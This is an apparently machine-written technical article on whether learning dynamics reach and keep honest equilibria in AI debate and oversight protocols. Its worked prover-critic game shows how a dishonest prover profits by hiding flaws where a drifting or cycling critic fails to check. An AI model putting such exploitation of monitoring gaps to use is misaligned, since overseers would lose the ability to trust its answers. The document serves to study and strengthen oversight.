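# Learning dynamics and the stability of equilibria in AI oversight protocols and designed mechanisms

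## Protocols, equilibria and learning rules

An oversight protocol is a set of rules under which people supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for them to check directly. The rules set who acts when, what each participant may say and what reward each receives. In debate, the best-known family of protocols, two AI systems argue against each other about a question and a person judges the argument. Economists design similar rules for people and firms, which they call mechanisms. An auction, for example, sets who may bid and what the winner pays. Designers in both fields usually want participants to be honest, so they try to set rewards that make honesty an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by acting differently.

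Participants seldom begin at an equilibrium. AI systems acquire their behaviour in training, and bidders adjust theirs after seeing the results of earlier auctions. Researchers study learning dynamics to find out whether such adjustment, over many rounds of play, leads to an equilibrium, around one, or away from it. This matters for AI oversight because a protocol's mathematical guarantees describe play at equilibrium, but developers deploy whatever system training produces, whether or not it has reached one.

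### A debate and the game behind it

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the original debate protocol in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the debaters picked the right point to dispute, the judge only has to settle the last disputed point and does not have to compare the two places in every respect. Irving et al. base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they call an empirical matter for any particular setting.

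*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a protocol as a set of possible strategies for each debater (all language models of a certain design and size, say) and a verifier that turns the exchanged messages into a payoff between −1 and 1. One debater receives that payoff and the other receives its negative. Under the paper's definition, the protocol succeeds if, in every equilibrium of the resulting game, the answering debater correctly answers almost all questions.

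Proofs about equilibria are useful because a designer cannot list the arguments that a very capable system might find, or follow the path that training will take. Training rewards winning, so it keeps changing a debater as long as it finds changes that win more often, and it can settle only where it finds none. If the debater is honest at every such point, the designer does not need to predict the arguments.

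The reasoning has a gap, because training may stop only because it never tried the better strategies, or it may never settle. The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) acknowledges that the guarantees it hopes to prove are about the equilibria of games, and that researchers still need a reason to believe that converged training implies equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore begins its safety argument with the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium. Irving and colleagues (2018) could only hope that training would be stable. They also described how it might fail. The agents might become honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty because they no longer meet any, and then lose when a fluctuation in training makes an opponent dishonest.

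### Equilibrium concepts

"Equilibrium" can refer to several conditions, some stronger than others. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a page of UK AISI's research priorities, lists the robustness of alignment proposals to different equilibrium concepts among the questions the institute wants economists to study.

A player's strategy may be pure, which means a single action, or mixed, which means a probability for each action. Let $u_i$ stand for player $i$'s expected payoff and $x_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone else. A set of strategies $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative $x_i$,

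$$u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*).$$

The inequality allows ties. The equilibrium is strict if every deviation makes the deviating player worse off. Strict equilibria are always pure, because a player who mixes two actions at equilibrium must get the same payoff from both, and could switch to either one without doing worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, and mutual betrayal is a strict equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium has both players choosing each side half the time, so it is not strict.

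A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good as any other whatever the opponents do, and strictly dominant if it is always better. Betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma is strictly dominant. A player with a dominant strategy does not need to predict what the others will do, whereas a Nash equilibrium strategy may be a good choice only against the strategies that the others play in that equilibrium.

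A Stackelberg equilibrium adds an order of play. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and replies optimally. The leader chooses the commitment that gives it the highest payoff given that reply. Commitment can change behaviour substantially. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer visits than there are periods in which an inspectee could break the rules. Without commitment, both sides randomise. If a detected violation harms both sides and the inspector can commit to the same random schedule, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as visits remain, and the inspector is better off.

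In a debate protocol, dominance and a Stackelberg guarantee differ in what the honest side has to know. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain the difference for a critic, Bob, who faces a dishonest debater, Alice. Under the Stackelberg guarantee, Bob has a winning strategy against each of Alice's strategies, but it may depend on hers in a complicated way. Under dominance, the same honest strategy works for Bob against all of them. They add that dominant-strategy equilibria are much more stable to train for in practice, which is a claim about learning that the definitions alone do not establish.

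A refined equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that passes some further test, such as optimal play at every stage of the game (subgame perfection).

Since training stops after finitely many steps, the useful guarantees concern approximate equilibria. In an ε-Nash equilibrium no player can gain more than ε by deviating. For a two-player zero-sum game in which $R$ is the table of payoffs to the first player, $x$ that player's strategy and $y$ the opponent's, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, measure the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap:

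$$V(x,y) = \max_i\,(Ry)_i - \min_j\,(x^{\top}R)_j.$$

The duality gap is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best reply. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and if it is at most ε, the strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. Exploitability is the one-sided counterpart, which measures how much more the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed strategy than against equilibrium play.

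A learner's regret over $T$ rounds is the difference between what the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned and what the learner earned. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with matching pennies against an opponent who shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The player who wants the coins to match would have earned $0.2T$ by always showing tails. If that player earned $0.05T$, their regret is $0.15T$, or 0.15 per round.

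### Four learning rules

A learner plays action $a$ in round $t$ with probability $x_t(a)$. That action would earn $u_t(a)$ against the opponents' play in that round, and $\bar u_t$ is the learner's average payoff over its own mix of actions. The learning rate η sets the size of each step.

Best response is the simplest rule. The learner moves all its weight to whatever would have done best against the opponents' latest play:

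$$x_{t+1} \in \arg\max_x \sum_a x(a)\,u_t(a).$$

The jumps make it easy to exploit. If the opponent in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails, a player who tries to match by copying the opponent's previous choice loses every round after the first. The player would have broken even by always choosing heads or always choosing tails.

Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, moves more gradually. It multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the action's payoff and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

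$$x_{t+1}(a) = \frac{x_t(a)\,e^{\eta u_t(a)}}{\sum_b x_t(b)\,e^{\eta u_t(b)}}.$$

As the steps become very small, the rule turns into the replicator dynamics, which biologists use for the shares of competing types in a population:

$$\dot x(a) = x(a)\,[u(a) - \bar u].$$

An action's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average, and an action with a share of zero stays at zero.

No-regret learning is a whole class of rules, and the definition looks only at results: a rule belongs to it if average regret goes to zero as the rounds accumulate, whatever the opponents do. Best response fails, as the alternating opponent shows. Multiplicative weights qualifies if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, for instance in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Most of the theory concerns a family called follow the regularized leader, whose update is

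$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \Big\{ \eta \sum_a x(a) \sum_{s\le t} u_s(a) - h(x) \Big\}.$$

The learner favours the actions with the highest total payoff so far, and the penalty $h$ keeps it from committing to one action too early. If $h$ is the negative entropy of the strategy, $\sum_a x(a)\log x(a)$, the update is again multiplicative weights.

Policy gradient is the basis of many common methods for training neural networks by reward. It changes the network's parameters θ in the direction that raises expected reward: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]$. In the smallest possible case the learner has one adjustable score $y(a)$ for each action, and a softmax function (exponentiate the scores, then rescale) turns the scores into probabilities. Hennes and colleagues write the update for that case as

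$$y_{t+1}(a) = y_t(a) + \eta\,x_t(a)\,[u_t(a) - \bar u_t].$$

In multiplicative weights the same scores move by $\eta u_t(a)$, without the factor $x_t(a)$. With that factor, the score of an action played once in a hundred rounds moves only a hundredth as far. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives the continuous-time version of the update with this factor and notes that it closely resembles the replicator equation but is not identical to it. Natural gradient ascent, which measures step size by the change in the probabilities instead of the parameters, does recover the replicator equation.

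All the one-line updates above assume the learner finds out what every action would have earned, but a debater learns only how well its own argument did. Theorists call this bandit feedback. A standard way to handle it is to divide the observed payoff by the probability of the chosen action, which gives rare actions more weight when they come up but makes the estimates noisy.

### What it means for an equilibrium to survive learning

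Theorists have proved most about average play. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game use no-regret rules, the averages of their strategies over all rounds approach a Nash equilibrium. This can happen even when neither player's current strategy is close to the equilibrium. For example, a player who shows heads for a thousand rounds and then tails for a thousand averages half and half without playing that mix in any round. With more players, or payoffs that are not zero-sum, the averages approach only a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) recalls an earlier result that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are strictly worse than some alternative.

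A developer normally deploys the network that exists when training ends, so the last iterate, the strategy in use at that moment, is more relevant. The last iterate can behave quite differently under the same rules. Bailey and Piliouras found that when two multiplicative-weights learners meet in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium mixes all the actions, their strategies drift away from it towards the edge of the strategy space. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) starts from this finding. In continuous time the players circle instead. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that follow-the-regularized-leader play in such games keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began. Other rules do converge. Fasoulakis and colleagues study a variant of multiplicative weights that first takes a large trial step and then updates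 against the opponent's trial strategy. They show that its duality gap shrinks geometrically in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium, at a rate that depends on the game. They also prove that the variant is not a no-regret rule, so the last iterate can converge without low regret.

An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close and eventually converges to it. With noisy feedback, a single unlucky estimate can move a learner far from the equilibrium, so Giannou and colleagues require only that play stay close and converge with a probability as near to one as desired. The worry about debaters who forget how to answer a liar concerns stability in this sense.

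Training may never reach an equilibrium, even one that is asymptotically stable. When drivers choose a side of the road, everyone driving on the left is a strict equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. A few drivers on the wrong side upset neither, and the convention that emerges depends on how most people drove at the start. In a game with several equilibria, no learning rule can reach one particular equilibrium from every starting point. Hart and Mas-Colell showed more generally that if each player's updates ignore the other players' payoffs, no rule leads to Nash equilibrium in all games. The analysis therefore has to consider which starting points occur in practice. Buhl and colleagues imagine debaters that start as a language model trained to predict text, with the habits of argument it learned from that text.

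### The hidden-flaw game

Readers can work through these ideas by hand in a small game. A prover places a flaw in one of two parts of an argument, and a critic has time to check only one part. They choose at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice. The prover earns 1 if the critic misses the flaw and loses 2 if the critic finds it. The critic's payoff is the negative of the prover's.

In version one, the prover must defend a false answer and chooses only where to hide the flaw. In version two, it may also answer honestly, which gives both players a payoff of 0 wherever the critic checks. The table gives the prover's payoffs.

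| Prover's choice | Critic checks place 1 | Critic checks place 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the flaw in place 1 | −2 | +1 |
| Hide the flaw in place 2 | +1 | −2 |
| Answer honestly (version two only) | 0 | 0 |

The game closely resembles the inspection games that von Stengel analyses, which have long been used to model arms control and tax auditing. In those games too, the inspector cannot check everything, and the inspected party wants to break the rules where the inspector isn't checking.

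The learning rules differ after just one round of version one. Suppose the critic checks place 1 with probability 0.7 and the prover currently uses each hiding place half the time. The prover's average payoff is 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 1 = −1.1 for hiding in place 1 and 0.1 for hiding in place 2. A best-response prover switches entirely to place 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, multiplicative weights raises the probability of place 2 from 50% to about 65%, and policy gradient on the two scores raises it to about 57%. The critic is also learning, and once it begins to check place 2 more often, the payoffs the prover used for its last step are out of date.

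## Debate as a zero-sum game between two learners

In symmetric debate, both debaters have the same role, and one wins exactly when the other loses. Irving and colleagues proposed training them by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs did. Their main theoretical result is that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who can only do short computations could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

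In a debate about how many primes there are below some huge number, Alice states the total and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until the range contains a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. Alice's best opening is the true count, because Bob then has no winning reply.

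But Bob has to find the false half at every step, and the theorem does not establish whether training gives him that skill. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states the requirement that self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium in which both copies of the agent try to help the user. Convergence would not be enough if the game also had dishonest equilibria, which can exist when neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument.

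### Why average play approaches equilibrium

Let $R$ be the table of payoffs to one debater, $x_t$ and $y_t$ the two debaters' strategies in round $t$, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the averages of those strategies over $T$ rounds. The best fixed action in hindsight would have earned the first debater $T\max_i (R\bar y)_i$, because payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities. The two regrets are therefore

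$$\text{Reg}_1 = T\max_i (R\bar y)_i - \sum_t x_t^{\top}Ry_t, \qquad \text{Reg}_2 = \sum_t x_t^{\top}Ry_t - T\min_j (\bar x^{\top}R)_j.$$

When we add them, the rewards that the debaters actually earned cancel, since one debater's gain is the other's loss. What remains is the duality gap of the average strategies:

$$V(\bar x,\bar y) = \frac{\text{Reg}_1 + \text{Reg}_2}{T}.$$

If both debaters' average regret per round goes to zero, the right-hand side also goes to zero and the averages approach a Nash equilibrium. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) credits this theorem to a 1999 paper by Freund and Schapire. With $N$ actions and a well-chosen learning rate, multiplicative weights has total regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving the gap takes about four times as many rounds.

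The proof doesn't depend on the order in which the strategies appeared, so it would still hold if the debaters swung between extremes, as long as the swings averaged out.

### Cycling in the hidden-flaw game

They do swing in version one of the hidden-flaw game, where the prover must hide a flaw in one of two places and the critic can check only one. Let $p$ be the chance that the flaw is in place 1 and $q$ the chance that the critic checks place 1. A flaw in place 1 earns the prover $1-3q$ on average, and a flaw in place 2 earns $3q-2$. The only equilibrium is $p=q=0.5$, where the prover earns −0.5. Under the replicator dynamics,

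$$\dot p = 3p(1-p)(1-2q), \qquad \dot q = 3q(1-q)(2p-1).$$

The prover moves towards the place that the critic neglects, while the critic moves towards the place that the prover favours. The logarithm of $p(1-p)$ changes at the rate $3(1-2p)(1-2q)$, and the logarithm of $q(1-q)$ changes at exactly the opposite rate, so the product

$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

never changes. It has its largest value, 0.0625, at the equilibrium. Play that starts anywhere else has a smaller product and can never get there.

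Suppose the prover starts with $p=0.8$ and the critic with $q=0.5$, so the product is 0.04. The critic begins to check place 1 more often, and the prover responds by moving its flaws to place 2. By the time the prover uses both places equally, $q$ has risen to 0.8. The prover keeps moving, the critic follows, and half a cycle later $q$ has fallen to 0.2. After that, $q$ keeps swinging between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

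At $q=0.2$ a flaw in place 1 earns the prover +0.4, compared with −0.5 at equilibrium. A developer who stopped training at that moment would deploy a critic that misses such a flaw 80% of the time. The duality gap is at least 0.9 everywhere on this loop.

The averages over each lap still match the equilibrium. The log-odds of the prover's choice, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, change at the rate $3(1-2q)$ and return to their starting value after each lap, so $q$ averages 0.5 over the lap. The same argument applies to $p$. The prover's reward also averages −0.5. A developer who monitored only average strategies and average rewards would wrongly conclude that training had converged.

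### Larger games and finite steps

This loop is an example of the recurrent play that *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* proves for zero-sum games with an equilibrium that mixes all the actions. The learning process preserves volume when we describe play by the differences between the actions' total payoffs so far, so a region of starting points can't shrink to a single point. A generalisation of the product above also stays constant, which keeps those differences bounded. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then implies that play is recurrent from almost every starting point. The result holds even if the players use different penalties $h$ in their follow-the-regularized-leader updates.

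If no equilibrium uses all the actions, learners gradually drop the actions that appear in no equilibrium and cycle among the rest. They settle at a point only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. A debate could therefore settle if each side had one fixed best strategy, but a critic who can't check everything has to be unpredictable, which requires a mixed strategy.

Real training proceeds in discrete steps, and with multiplicative weights these steps make the strategies spiral outwards. In the hidden-flaw game, each step moves the log-odds of $p$ and $q$ in a straight line tangent to the closed loop at that point. Because the loop curves inwards, the step always lands outside it. With a learning rate of 0.5 and the same starting point, the critic's probability of checking place 1 rises to 0.91 after three steps. By the tenth step it is below 0.01, and a flaw hidden there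 earns the prover almost the full reward of 1. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but does not reverse it.

Bailey and Piliouras found this outward drift in 2018, and Cheung proved it independently. As *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) summarises their results, the KL divergence between a fully mixed equilibrium and current play strictly increases under multiplicative weights. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and in the hidden-flaw game it rises exactly when the product $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ falls. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, play does not even stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that under multiplicative weights with random feedback, play concentrates around deterministic choices,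 even in games like matching pennies, where the equilibrium is evenly mixed.

Low regret does not guarantee that play converges to equilibrium. In continuous time, average regret shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ while play cycles. Bailey and Piliouras (2019) prove in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that when gradient descent uses a fixed step size in two-by-two games, average regret still vanishes even though the strategies move away from equilibrium.

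### Updates that settle

One remedy is to have each learner anticipate the opponent's next move. Optimistic multiplicative weights replaces the latest payoff $u_t(a)$ with $2u_t(a)-u_{t-1}(a)$, which amounts to forecasting that the last change in payoffs will repeat. When the critic has just begun to check place 1 more often, an optimistic prover leaves place 1 sooner, and the loop shrinks. The extra-gradient method has a similar effect. It takes a trial step, evaluates the payoffs there, and uses them to update from the original point.

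Optimism works only if the learning rate is small enough. In the hidden-flaw game, a linear approximation around the equilibrium shows that nearby play spirals inwards if the rate is below $2/(3\sqrt3)$, or about 0.38. At 0.5, even optimistic learners move away from the equilibrium.

Another approach damps the dynamics by subtracting a penalty from each player's payoff when its probabilities differ from a reference strategy. If the reference in the hidden-flaw game is an even split, the product $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ rises steadily and play converges to the equilibrium from any mixed starting point.

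The drawback is that the learners converge to the equilibrium of the altered game, which matches the original equilibrium here only because the reference happens to be that equilibrium. Suppose the prover's reference puts the flaw in place 1 with probability 0.8, the critic's reference is an even split, and each player's penalty equals the KL divergence from its reference. Play then settles near $p=0.61$ and $q=0.66$. Against that critic, the prover gets about −0.03 by putting the flaw in place 2, which is far better for it than −0.5. Developers often train language models with a KL penalty of this kind, which keeps the model near an earlier version of itself. A designer who wants the original equilibrium has to shrink the penalty over time or keep moving the reference to the current strategy.

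*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists optimistic and extra-gradient methods among several that provably converge in zero-sum games. It also shows that no such method can converge in every game. In one game with two players and three actions each, every deterministic learning rule without memory has starting points from which play does not end at a Nash equilibrium. A debate is no longer zero-sum if the designer adds rewards that both debaters can gain or lose together, so the convergence guarantees may not hold after changes to the protocol. The guarantees also apply to methods that update probabilities directly, whereas a neural network updates parameters that many of its actions share.

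### Deploying an average strategy

A developer could instead accept the cycling and deploy the average by saving copies of the network throughout training (checkpoints), drawing one at random for each debate, and letting it play the whole debate. Over many debates, the critic in the hidden-flaw game would then check each place half the time. The critic's guarantee would hold against any prover, including one that never appeared in training, because the duality gap is measured against the best possible reply.

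The theorem does not cover averaging the networks' weights, which can produce a different strategy from choosing a checkpoint at random, even in a network with one score per action. If one checkpoint hides the flaw in place 1 with probability 0.5 and another does so with probability 0.99, choosing between them with equal probability gives 0.745, while averaging their scores gives about 0.91. A large network applies many more transformations before it produces a word, so its averaged weights need not correspond to any mixture of the strategies it had learned.

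Sampling requires the developer to store and run many models, including poor ones from early in training. The choice of checkpoint must also be hidden from the opponent. If a prover can recognise the critic that checks place 1 only 20% of the time, it can again earn +0.4.

### Debates with too many possible arguments

All these learning rules keep a score for every action. In a debate, the actions are whole arguments, and the number of possible arguments grows exponentially with their length. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how a debater could have low regret without listing every possible argument.

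They assume access to an optimisation oracle, a procedure that returns the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. According to a lower bound they cite, an efficient learner that relies on even an exact oracle can still have regret of order $\sqrt N$, which is $2^{500}$ when there are $2^{1000}$ possible arguments. The learner's choice changes too easily, as it does with best response in matching pennies.

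A smooth oracle solves this problem by adding a random amount to each action's total before picking the highest. The probability of each choice then changes gradually as the history grows. The resulting rule, known as follow the perturbed leader, calls the oracle once per round and has expected regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. With $2^{1000}$ arguments, $\ln N$ is only about 693, so about 280,000 rounds would reduce average regret to about 0.05, ignoring constant factors.

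The number of rounds looks manageable because the oracle is assumed to find the best argument among all $2^{1000}$, which a real debater may never try during training. Chen and colleagues' experiment does not test this assumption, because it involves no training. They had GPT-3.5 play both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with up to five rounds of debate per question. Only the debaters could read the passage. The researchers imitated a smooth oracle by adding noise to the scores the debaters saw, sampling the debaters' words more randomly, or both. Only the combination improved the judge's accuracy significantly, and its one-tailed p-value of 0.045 is weak evidence after three comparisons with the same control group.

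Buzaglo and colleagues use the fact that most possible texts are useless. In their hidden game, each of $r$ unknown actions earns at least 1 whatever the opponent does, and every other action earns at most some $\rho<1$. The learner starts with one arbitrary action and repeatedly adds best replies to its past play. Every best reply is one of the $r$ hidden actions, so the learner finds good actions without searching through bad ones.

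Their algorithm keeps ordinary regret at order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ in any game. If a hidden set exists, it also keeps swap regret at order $\sqrt{Tr^3\log r}$, which does not depend on $N$. Swap regret, a stricter measure than ordinary regret, is what the player could have gained by replacing every use of each action with the best substitute for that action. In games that are not zero-sum, low swap regret leads average play to correlated equilibria, a smaller and more sensible set than the coarse correlated equilibria.

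The paper gives the set of grammatical sentences as an example of a hidden set, and also mentions relevant arguments. A fluent lie would belong to both. In the hidden-flaw game, which hiding place is better depends on what the critic does, so the theorem would not help the prover choose between them. The theorem explains how debaters might stop producing nonsense, but whether they become honest depends on the game that remains among the plausible arguments. The paper contains no experiments and names a version that works for large language models as the most important next step.

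### When debaters have to learn the judge's rule

Both papers treat debate as a fixed table of payoffs. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that debaters in such a model never have to learn how the judge decides, and that the model assumes the equilibrium answer is correct. In their model, a Proposer answers a yes-or-no question each round and defends the answer with short statements called certificates. A Responder replies with its own certificates, and a judge then applies a fixed rule to the exchange to reach a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible rules but not which one the judge uses, and they see each verdict but never the correct answer. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues measure success by how many wrong answers the Proposer gives.

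A debater's regret here is the number of losses it could have avoided if it had known the judge's rule. The number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. A round is irrefutable if the Proposer gives the correct answer with certificates that no reply can defeat. Irrefutable rounds contain no wrong answers, and only the Responder loses in them. In every other round, exactly one debater loses, and these losses make up the total regret.

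For some sets of rules, however, the best achievable regret is too large for this ceiling to be useful. In Lechner and colleagues' example there is one special question, $e$, and an endless supply of numbered questions. The answer to every numbered question is 0, and the debaters know it. The answer to $e$ is either 0 or 1, and they do not know which. When the question is $e$, the judge announces the correct answer whatever anyone says. Each numbered question has a secret code, 0 or 1, and the judge's verdict depends on whether the Proposer states it:

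| Numbered question | Responder says 0 | Responder says 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer states the right code | 0 | 0 |
| Proposer states the wrong code | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating debaters find this easy. They answer 0 to every numbered question and guess the first time they see $e$. The verdict then reveals the answer to $e$, so they make at most one mistake, however long they play.

If the debaters are adversarial and every question is a new numbered one, the Proposer has to guess the question's code. It guesses wrong half the time, and then the Responder says 1 and the Proposer loses even though its answer was correct. No strategy can avoid losing about half of $T$ such rounds, so the lowest worst-case regret is $T/2$. A Proposer that also guesses at random every time it sees $e$, and never remembers the verdict, still has regret of at most $T/2$, so it is optimal by the worst-case standard.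 Yet if every question is $e$, it gives about $T/2$ wrong answers.

The proof shows that optimal adversarial play, in the worst-case sense, does not guarantee learning in such cases. It gives one optimal pair of debaters that fails to learn. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that learning is impossible for adversarial debaters in these cases, but another Proposer could remember the answer to $e$ without increasing its worst-case regret. Ordinary reward training would probably produce such a Proposer, since remembering wins more rounds.

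Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. The debaters' shared goal is to minimise wrong answers, but the correct answers are never revealed, so a developer cannot reward the pair for reaching them. Their analysis also assumes debaters who already want to find the truth, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed competition as a way to get honest answers from systems that may not share that aim.

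### Wrong verdicts

Even cooperating debaters can make many more mistakes when the judge errs. Lechner and colleagues assign each set of rules a debate learning dimension $d$, which equals the smallest mistake bound that a deterministic cooperating pair can guarantee when every verdict is right. They prove that for every $d$, some sets of rules with that dimension are such that $k$ corrupted verdicts force $\Omega(dk)$ mistakes, meaning at least some constant times $d\times k$.

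The construction repeats a single question and allows $4d$ possible certificates. Either the answer is 0 and the judge always announces 0, or the answer is 1 and exactly one certificate, unknown to the debaters, makes the judge announce 1. If the verdicts are reliable, the two debaters can test two certificates per round and cover them all in $2d$ rounds. If they alternate between answering 0 and 1 during the search, they make at most $d$ mistakes and then know the answer.

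An adversary then changes the first $k$ verdicts of 1 to 0. A certificate that has failed $k$ times may still be correct, so the debaters must try each one $k+1$ times. With $d=10$ and $k=5$, the search grows from 20 rounds to 120, and the same alternating strategy makes up to 60 mistakes instead of 10. A better strategy can reduce the number of mistakes only by a constant factor, because until a 1 appears, the debaters have little evidence to tell a true 0 from a 1 that the adversary has changed.

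In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each prediction, $k$ corrupted labels cause about $k$ mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly, so the learner's error rate approaches the rate of corruption. In debate, the error rate can remain several times higher than the rate of corruption while the judge keeps making errors. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy that makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average for any set of rules with a finite dimension $d$. The lower bound depends on an adversary that corrupts exactly the verdicts that matter most. Human errors scattered at random would do less harm in this construction, but a judge who consistently misunderstands one kind of argument could come close to the worst case.

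## Which equilibria adaptive play keeps: strict, mixed and refined

In version two of the hidden-flaw game, the prover can avoid the endless circling of version one by answering honestly, which earns it 0. Hiding a flaw still earns it $1-3q$ in place 1 and $3q-2$ in place 2, where $q$ is the chance that the critic checks place 1. Neither payoff is positive when $q$ is from 1/3 to 2/3, so honesty is a best reply to any $q$ in that range. The equilibria of version two are exactly those in which the prover is honest and the critic's $q$ is in that range.

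But the critic has no incentive to stay in the range, because an honest argument contains no flaw and the critic earns 0 wherever it looks. If $q$ drifts up to 0.8, the prover earns +0.4 by putting a flaw in place 2, so honesty is no longer its best reply.

Many checking protocols share this weakness. A checker rewarded for finding errors finds none when the prover makes none, so careful and careless checking earn the same reward. Penalising the checker for effort makes the problem worse, because it would then stop checking an honest prover, and the prover would start to lie. Always checking the same place also fails, because the prover would lie in the other. An honest equilibrium in this game therefore requires the checker to randomise, which it will do only if its options earn the same expected reward.

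### Critic drift

Let $h$ be the probability that the prover answers honestly, and let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that it hides a flaw in place 1 and in place 2. Under the replicator dynamics, the logarithm of the product

$$h^2\,q(1-q)$$

grows at the rate $a+b$, which is how often the prover currently lies. The product can never exceed 1/4, so the lying has to die out, and $q$ then settles. It can't settle outside the range from 1/3 to 2/3, because one of the hiding places would pay there and the prover would use it more. Play therefore ends at an honest equilibrium from any starting point at which both players use all their options. The honest option turns the endless loop of version one into convergence.

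As the lies disappear, so does the pressure on the critic to change. Suppose the critic checks each place half the time, and a fluctuation in training makes an honest prover hide a flaw in place 1 in 5% of debates. These lies lose on average, so they die out, but by then the critic has learned to check place 1 more often and $q$ has risen to 0.56. With no lies left, nothing pushes $q$ back to 0.5. Three more fluctuations of the same kind raise it to 0.61, 0.65 and 0.69, past the point where the prover gains by hiding a flaw in place 2. Random noise in the critic's own updates can have the same effect without any lies.

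The damage depends on how far the critic has drifted when the prover tries place 2 again. If $q$ is 0.8 and lies are still very rare, they spread to about 5% of debates before the critic's response drives them out, and $q$ ends at 0.51. If $q$ is 0.95, lies spread to about a third of debates and the critic overshoots to 0.24, where flaws in place 1 benefit the prover. A prover that regularly tries both places corrects the critic while the error is small, but once it stops lying altogether, the replicator dynamics never bring the lies back and the critic goes uncorrected. A designer could then correct the critic by planting flaws in whichever place it currently neglects.

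### Why regularized learners settle only at strict equilibria

Deviating from a strict equilibrium still lowers a player's payoff when the other players are only near their equilibrium strategies. Giannou and colleagues prove that in any finite game, players who use the follow-the-regularized-leader algorithm are very likely to return to a strict equilibrium after a small enough disturbance, even with bandit feedback.

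Their proof tracks a measure of distance from the equilibrium, which for multiplicative weights is the KL divergence. Near a strict equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action earns more than the alternatives, which reduces the distance on average in every round. Noise in the observed payoffs can increase the distance, but if the learning rate shrinks fast enough, the total effect of the noise stays small and play that starts close enough never leaves the neighbourhood. The rate must not shrink so fast that learning effectively stops. With bandit feedback, players also have to try random actions occasionally. In one schedule that works, the learning rate falls slightly faster than $n^{-2/3}$ and the frequency of random actions slightly faster than $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of rounds so far.

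Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, prove that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable when regularized learners adjust continuously and see all their payoffs exactly. They show that the volume preservation behind cycling in zero-sum games holds in every game, because the payoff that drives an action's score depends on the other players' behavior, not on the player's own scores.

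If an equilibrium mixes all the actions, the strategies close to it correspond to a bounded region of score differences. Asymptotic stability would require that region to shrink to a point, which is impossible. Near a pure equilibrium the corresponding region is unbounded, because one action's lead in score can grow forever while the strategies converge. When an equilibrium mixes only some of the actions, Flokas and colleagues restrict the game to those actions and apply the first argument. In version two, the restricted game has an honest prover and a critic whose two options are equally good, so every value of $q$ is a resting point and none attracts the others.

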